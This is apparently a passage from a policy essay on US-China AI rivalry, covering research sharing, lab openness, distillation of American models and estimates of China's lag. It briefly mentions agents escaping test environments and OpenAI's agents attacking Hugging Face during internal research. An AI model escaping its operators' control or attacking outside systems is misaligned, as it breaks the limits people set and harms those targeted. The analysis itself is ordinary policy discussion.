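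China has also restricted scientific exchange. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Quincy Institute points out that China's plan for 2016 to 2020 had a separate programme for international cooperation in science and technology, but the two plans since then have no such section. The institute warns against reading this as a loss of interest in cooperation.

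### The argument over NeurIPS

The AI conference NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, alongside its main one in San Diego, partly because some researchers could not get American visas.

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS announced that they could not provide services such as peer review to institutions under American sanctions, citing a list that included several large Chinese technology companies. Chinese researchers threatened a boycott, and the state-backed China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for scholars to attend. The organisers withdrew the broad restriction within days and said it had resulted from a misunderstanding with their lawyers.

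The episode had little direct effect on access, but it shows how easily a conference could split along national lines. A Chinese scientist whose employer no longer gives credit for NeurIPS papers has good reason to submit work to a conference in China instead. American researchers could still read the paper, but they would be less likely to meet its author.

### What the leading laboratories still publish

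Companies can also cut off exchange without government action. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave test results but left out the model's size, design, training data and computing, citing competition and safety. Google had published the transformer openly, and its rivals built on it, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

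The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the decline reflects new questions and newly included companies, but the decline is consistent with other signs that leading developers are disclosing less.

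Some Chinese companies have instead been open about their research. DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 model and, in September 2025, a peer-reviewed paper on it in *Nature*. A company that is behind has fewer secrets to protect and benefits more from the attention, so DeepSeek may become less open if it takes the lead.

### Sharing safety results and keeping capabilities secret

Many people who want to restrict China's access to AI still want to share safety research with it. Knowing how to stop a model from escaping its operators' control helps prevent an accident that could harm both countries, without helping a rival win as knowledge of how to make models more powerful would. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports this view, because in the model faster progress on safety makes companies willing to slow down at lower levels of danger.

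During the Cold War, the American government competed fiercely with the Soviet Union but kept some scientific channels open. According to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, it did so where the public benefit was clear or where contact helped it judge Soviet abilities. The second reason would also apply to AI. An American researcher who visits a laboratory in Shanghai learns how good its work is, which could correct exaggerated fears about a Chinese lead.

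The strongest objection to sharing safety research with rivals is that it is hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described how to train an AI system from people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it do what people want. Five years later OpenAI used a version of this method on its language models. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made the models less likely to produce harmful text, but it also made them far more useful and led directly to ChatGPT. Anyone who had shared it with a rival as safety research would also have given away a very valuable commercial technique.

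Sharing tests for dangerous abilities raises a similar problem. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help design a weapon would let another developer check for the same weakness, but it would also show anyone who wanted the weapon how to get the same help. Developers can publish the result and withhold the method, but then nobody else can repeat the test.

Some kinds of safety work are easier to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, judges research areas by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It considers shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements the most suitable. A warning that an agent has escaped from a particular kind of test environment also seems fairly safe to share,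 because it tells a rival what to check without explaining how to build a better agent.

Even if countries could share safety research without sharing any capability research, the race might not become safer. States may respond to safer technology by deploying it sooner, as in the draft by Stafford and colleagues. In Gan's model, laboratories slow down because they share capability results, so they would still have the same reason to hurry if they shared only safety results.

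I think the case for sharing is strongest where a rival will deploy a system whatever happens.

### The channels that exist

The best-established international channel is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. China and the United States both took part. A second edition followed in February 2026, but according to Time magazine, the United States declined to endorse it. The report reviews mostly public research, so it can help governments agree on the facts but does little to spread companies' unpublished findings.

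Companies exchange some unpublished safety information directly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to tell each other about weaknesses and threats. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The forum has no Chinese members. The official network of AI safety institutes, which began work in 2024 with ten members including the United States, Britain and Japan, also started without China.

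China has been building its own channel, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and it was founded in July 2026. China presents it as a way to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries and to coordinate rules. That makes it a natural place to exchange models and training, but a less obvious one for American laboratories to report a dangerous failure.

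## Open models, copying and how much followers depend on leaders

Chinese AI companies learn a great deal from American ones without any agreement to share, and American companies now learn some things from Chinese ones. If American developers slowed down and Chinese developers kept their current speed, the Chinese developers would soon take the lead. But if much of their speed comes from following American work, they would slow down too.

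### What a follower can learn from

A follower can read a leader's papers, hire its former staff and imitate its products. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a laboratory with little compute might keep up with richer ones: finding better algorithms and data faster than they do, replicating their innovations, or training on their models' output. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them, while the other two mainly help it catch up, and only if they help the poorer laboratory much more than the richer ones.

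Waiting also saves money. Developers pay high prices for new specialised datasets and for practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. According to ChinaTalk, sellers often offer the same products to more buyers at far lower prices some months later. ChinaTalk calls these advantages "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another.

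Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, gets the most attention. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said it appeals to developers because it automatically generates the large volumes of good training data they need. It also lets a follower skip part of the leader's reinforcement learning, which is expensive because a model has to find good answers by trial and error. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts for each success it can learn from. If training on a stronger model's worked answers first raises its success rate to one in 20, it needs about 20.

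The published experiments show large gains for small models. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A laboratory at Berkeley spent less than $450 training a reasoning model that matched a much larger one, Quanta Magazine reports. But small models have more room to improve, so a company whose model is already close to the frontier should gain less from each example.

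### How close the open models are

Most leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is a rough guide to how closely followers can keep up with leaders. Epoch AI puts the average lag for 2026 at four months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones within roughly a year, but this seems unlikely because the developers of open models learn so much from closed ones.

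Other researchers disagree even about whether the gap is growing. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and said the gap was widening, while an independent index showed the gap holding fairly steady.

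American models lead in the newest figures. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and warns that the general gap could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model scores 47 and the best American one 65. In September the best open model was only three points behind the leader, but the index has since changed its tests, so some of the apparent growth in the gap comes from the new scoring.

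Developers use Chinese open models heavily. In Mozilla's count of August traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. The count excludes people who use a company's own chatbot and companies that run models on their own machines. Few companies may run the largest models themselves, because Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs a cluster of expensive chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, so a hospital that wants to keep its data in the building is further behind than the headline lag.

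Releasing the weights also helps a developer that is short of chips, because other companies can run the model for customers. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers.

### What American companies take from China

American developers have built products directly on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes programming tools, based its coding model on one, and this made Cursor's model much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The Berkeley laboratory with the $450 budget started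 from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and used another as the teacher.

Methods also spread from Chinese laboratories to the rest of the industry. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have developed advances in model design and training that are "now industry standards". Examples include DeepSeek's GRPO and its multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory needed to run a model by storing a compressed record of the text it has already read.

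The exchange is unequal because the leading American companies prohibit rivals from training on their models' output. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that an American start-up can lawfully learn from Kimi but not from GPT or Claude. This difference is real, although Sequoia invests in technology companies, some of which would benefit from cheaper models to learn from.

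### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google also described campaigns by Chinese companies. In September, Anthropic claimed that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made similar accusations in a memo but called legitimate distillation a valid part of AI development.

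Outsiders cannot check these counts, because only the companies have the records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. Even if the counts are right, they are weak evidence of the effect on Chinese models. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, but a single coding task can take hundreds of exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million, leaving only about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher on open models, judged the likely impact of the February campaigns to be very mixed.

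Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. That fits the accusations of copying, but the internet now contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and a model could pick up some of these habits from ordinary web pages.

The Chinese government rejected the claims and promised countermeasures if Washington used them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers. According to a reply from Fudan University in Shanghai, distillation is a widely accepted technique and the accusations were political. Its other objection was that the Frontier Model Forum, originally meant for safety research, had become a channel for detecting distillation.

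Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would stop distilling other companies' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he reasoned that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap with the leaders, and that it would be hard to truly surpass them that way. He acknowledged that giving up distillation was making ByteDance fall behind. His admission is better evidence that distillation matters than an American count of messages, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. He may have had other motives for the ban, since The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

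### Sixteen times the compute

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to estimate how much Chinese laboratories depend on American ones. According to ChinaTalk, IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes.

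A simple formula turns a compute advantage into a lead:

lead in months = 12 × ln(compute advantage) ÷ ln(annual growth in effective compute)

Effective compute accounts for both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software. A laboratory that doubles its chips and halves the computing needed for a given result has four times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, a 16-fold advantage equals a one-year lead. If it grows about 13-fold a year, the same advantage equals a 13-month lead, which matches IFP's figure.

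| Annual growth in effective compute | Lead from 16 times the compute | Left for copying to explain if the real gap is 7 months | If the real gap is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 20.7 months | 13.7 months | 11.7 months |
| 13-fold | 13.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 30-fold | 9.8 months | 2.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 60-fold | 8.1 months | 1.1 months | Nothing |

The last column matters because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk adds two months to the observed gap for this reason.

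Nobody knows the growth rate well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the cost of matching an existing model falls very fast. A critic in the discussion thinks its figures are too high but the common estimate of threefold a year is too low. If software improved 16-fold and the number of chips quadrupled each year, effective compute would grow 64-fold a year and the lead would be only eight months. But distillation is one of the things that make matching an old model cheap, so these fast estimates partly measure its effects and can't be used to show that it is unimportant.

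The compute advantage is uncertain too. American laboratories have far more customers, and the chips used to serve them are not available for research. If the laboratories' advantage in research compute is only eightfold, the 13-month figure falls to less than 10 months.

One part of IFP's estimate does not depend on the growth rate. 80,000 Hours reports that distillation closes about half the gap and compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These are the same result, because four times as many chips would cut a 16-fold advantage to fourfold, which is exactly half the gap on a logarithmic scale.

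The match with the observed gap is weak evidence that the estimate is right. IFP calibrated the effect of distillation partly on DeepSeek's experiments, which do not depend on the size of the national gap. But those experiments used small models and a teacher model whose answers DeepSeek could use without restriction, so extending the results to frontier models takes a lot of judgement. Several combinations of compute advantage, growth rate and copying would produce the same seven-month gap. And if distillation explained the whole difference, cheaper datasets, hired staff and Chinese ingenuity would have contributed nothing, though each must have some effect.

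ChinaTalk's writer thinks China is really about nine months behind, and that drafting as a whole, meaning the help China gets from following American developers, is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. Those estimates add up to a gap of more than 15 months without American help, but the article's summary gives 13 to 14.

The formula and Epoch AI also measure slightly different gaps. The formula estimates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, while Epoch AI measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The blogger scaling01 draws this distinction. The two gaps are equal if both sides grow at the same rate. If American effective compute grew 13-fold a year and Chinese eightfold, a 16-fold American advantage would be a gap of 13 months looking back and 16 months looking forward.

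Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. He agrees with IFP about the proportion, but the Hindustan Times article puts the present gap at three to six months, so doubling it would give at most a year.

### Chinese work that needs no American model

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an American AI company that also distils, argues that the effect of distillation is overstated. According to the paper, distilled data mostly gives a model a start before reinforcement learning, which produces the big gains. Chinese companies could pay experts at home to write similar data, but distilling is cheaper and easier. Losing access to the models they distil would therefore raise their costs more than it would weaken their own models.

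A good start is worth more than this argument suggests if it cuts the compute needed for later trial and error by a large factor, and companies short of chips need those savings most. Still, the argument weakens any estimate that assumes developers lose all the benefits of distillation once access ends, because they would replace some of the data.

ChinaTalk accepts that China also produces its own innovations but, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to discover better software faster than those with more, since they can run fewer experiments. Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* adds that much Chinese originality has gone into building products that imitate American ones. A source told its writer that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving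 cars by now. Chinese companies may therefore depend on American ones for direction as well as data, and a formula about compute does not account for this.

The companies' new defences could soon provide better evidence. Anthropic says they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it doubts that the effect will last. If distillation saves Chinese developers six months, the models they release in 2027 should be noticeably further behind American ones. However, the new American limits on rented compute began at about the same time, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had fewer chips. A wider gap would therefore be hard to attribute to either measure alone. ByteDance could be a useful comparison, since it gave up distillation months earlier, when it could still rent chips abroad.

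### If the United States slowed down

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, want to know what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. IFP's figures allow a rough answer. Suppose that Chinese developers' own work would keep them 13 months behind the path American companies would have followed at full speed, and that copying has brought them to 6.5.

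| American pace | Time until China leads if it keeps its present speed | Time until China leads if copying stops helping once it draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Half speed | 13 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 26 months | 52 months |

In a complete stop, Chinese developers could still learn from models already released, so they would catch up after 6.5 months in either case. Their own work alone would have taken 13 months to get there, and once they had caught up, they would have nobody ahead to learn from. China eventually takes the lead in every row, but even in the middle column this does not happen immediately, so the claim that a country loses its lead as soon as it slows down is wrong.

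The times in the last column could be too long or too short. Chinese researchers with frontier models could use them to speed up their own research, which would shorten the times. But the 13-month figure is based on the assumption that software improves as fast in China as in the United States, and some of that improvement comes from American discoveries. If those discoveries became rarer, the times would be longer.

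In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined two kinds of slowdown. The first limits what companies can put into research, for example by capping compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a substantial part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Because the formula for the lead is logarithmic, halving American compute would shorten a 13-month lead by 3.2 months, or by 5.2 months if effective compute grows only fivefold a year. If a cap instead stopped American compute from growing while Chinese compute tripled every year, the 16-fold American advantage would be gone in two and a half years.

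In the second scenario, companies keep building models but test them for longer before releasing them. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have older models to learn from. If copying always closes half the gap between what Chinese developers could do alone and the newest released model, a six-month delay would put their models 9.5 months behind the best American ones instead of 6.5. But the public would see a gap of only 3.5 months, because the best American models would be unreleased. Politicians might then conclude that the policy was losing the race, even though the actual lead had grown.

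A release delay protects the public from a badly tested model, but it doesn't slow research inside the company, which is where OpenAI's agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face. A delay also gives spies more to steal and makes restraint between rivals harder to sustain, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can race in secret for as long as their AI models stay hidden.

Amodei wants both a slower pace and an end to distillation, but the benefits of the two can't simply be added together. If the defences against distillation work, China falls back towards 13 months behind, and the United States has a longer lead that it can use to slow down. But Chinese progress then depends less on the American pace, so an American slowdown no longer holds China back. ByteDance's decision shows how this could happen. A company that learns to do without American models will be weaker for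 a while but much less affected by an American pause.

### How large a lead would be enough

During a visit to Washington, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, heard several people argue that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable about pacing AI development. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She infers from their policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Because nobody has defined a sufficient lead, she fears that the need to get ahead first will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

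Qian thinks the anxiety persists because people consider China's other strengths as well as the measured gap. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. China has many talented researchers, but at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of text on the web, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet.

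She is probably right about the next year or two, when chips will remain the tightest limit. Her case is weaker over a longer period. A slowdown would give China more time to learn to make good chips in large numbers, and if it succeeded, its electricity would matter a great deal.

People use similar estimates of the American lead to support opposite policies. David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". ChinaTalk starts from a similar figure and concludes that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. Anthropic has argued that acting on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but such a target also needs a reason for choosing that number.

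A lead can reasonably be considered large enough if it covers the time that safety work needs. A country that uses up a 13-month lead gains 13 extra months for that work, whether it stops for 13 months or goes at half speed for 26. That would cover the six-month stop that Aschenbrenner has in mind, but only barely the lower end of the extra one or two years that Amodei wants for alignment. The present gap of about seven months would not cover even one year.

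The lead in months is also an incomplete measure, because a follower with few chips needs longer to close the same gap. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion to Gan's paper on the race between laboratories, the 2026 model treats compute and capability as substitutes when no knowledge spreads between the countries. A lead of 11.6 months over a country with equal compute is worth the same as 7.3 months over one with half as much, or 4.9 months over one with a quarter. Extending the calculation to a country with a sixteenth as much gives a little over two months. A government that considered its rival's compute as well as the gap in months might find that it was already far enough ahead.

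### Whether openness cools the race

Gan found that laboratories would slow down if all of them published everything at once, because none could get ahead. At present, however, the followers publish their weights and many of their methods, while the leaders keep theirs secret. A leader can still get ahead, but it has cheap competitors a few months behind, and in the patent-race models a close rival makes a leader work harder.

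Open models also intensify the political race. When Kimi K3 reached first place on a popular coding leaderboard in July, Sacks argued that the United States should not slow AI down with excessive regulation. A closed model with the same score might have provoked the same response, but anyone could download and try this one.

Cheap open models could still slow the race by making the lead less profitable. If customers can get something almost as good for a third of the price within half a year, investors have less reason to pay for the next frontier model. There is little sign of this yet. Closed models earned 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. While the rewards of leading remain so large, openness by followers alone probably adds more pressure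 to race than it removes. Sharing would slow the race as it does in Gan's model only if the leaders published their methods too, and they have been publishing less.
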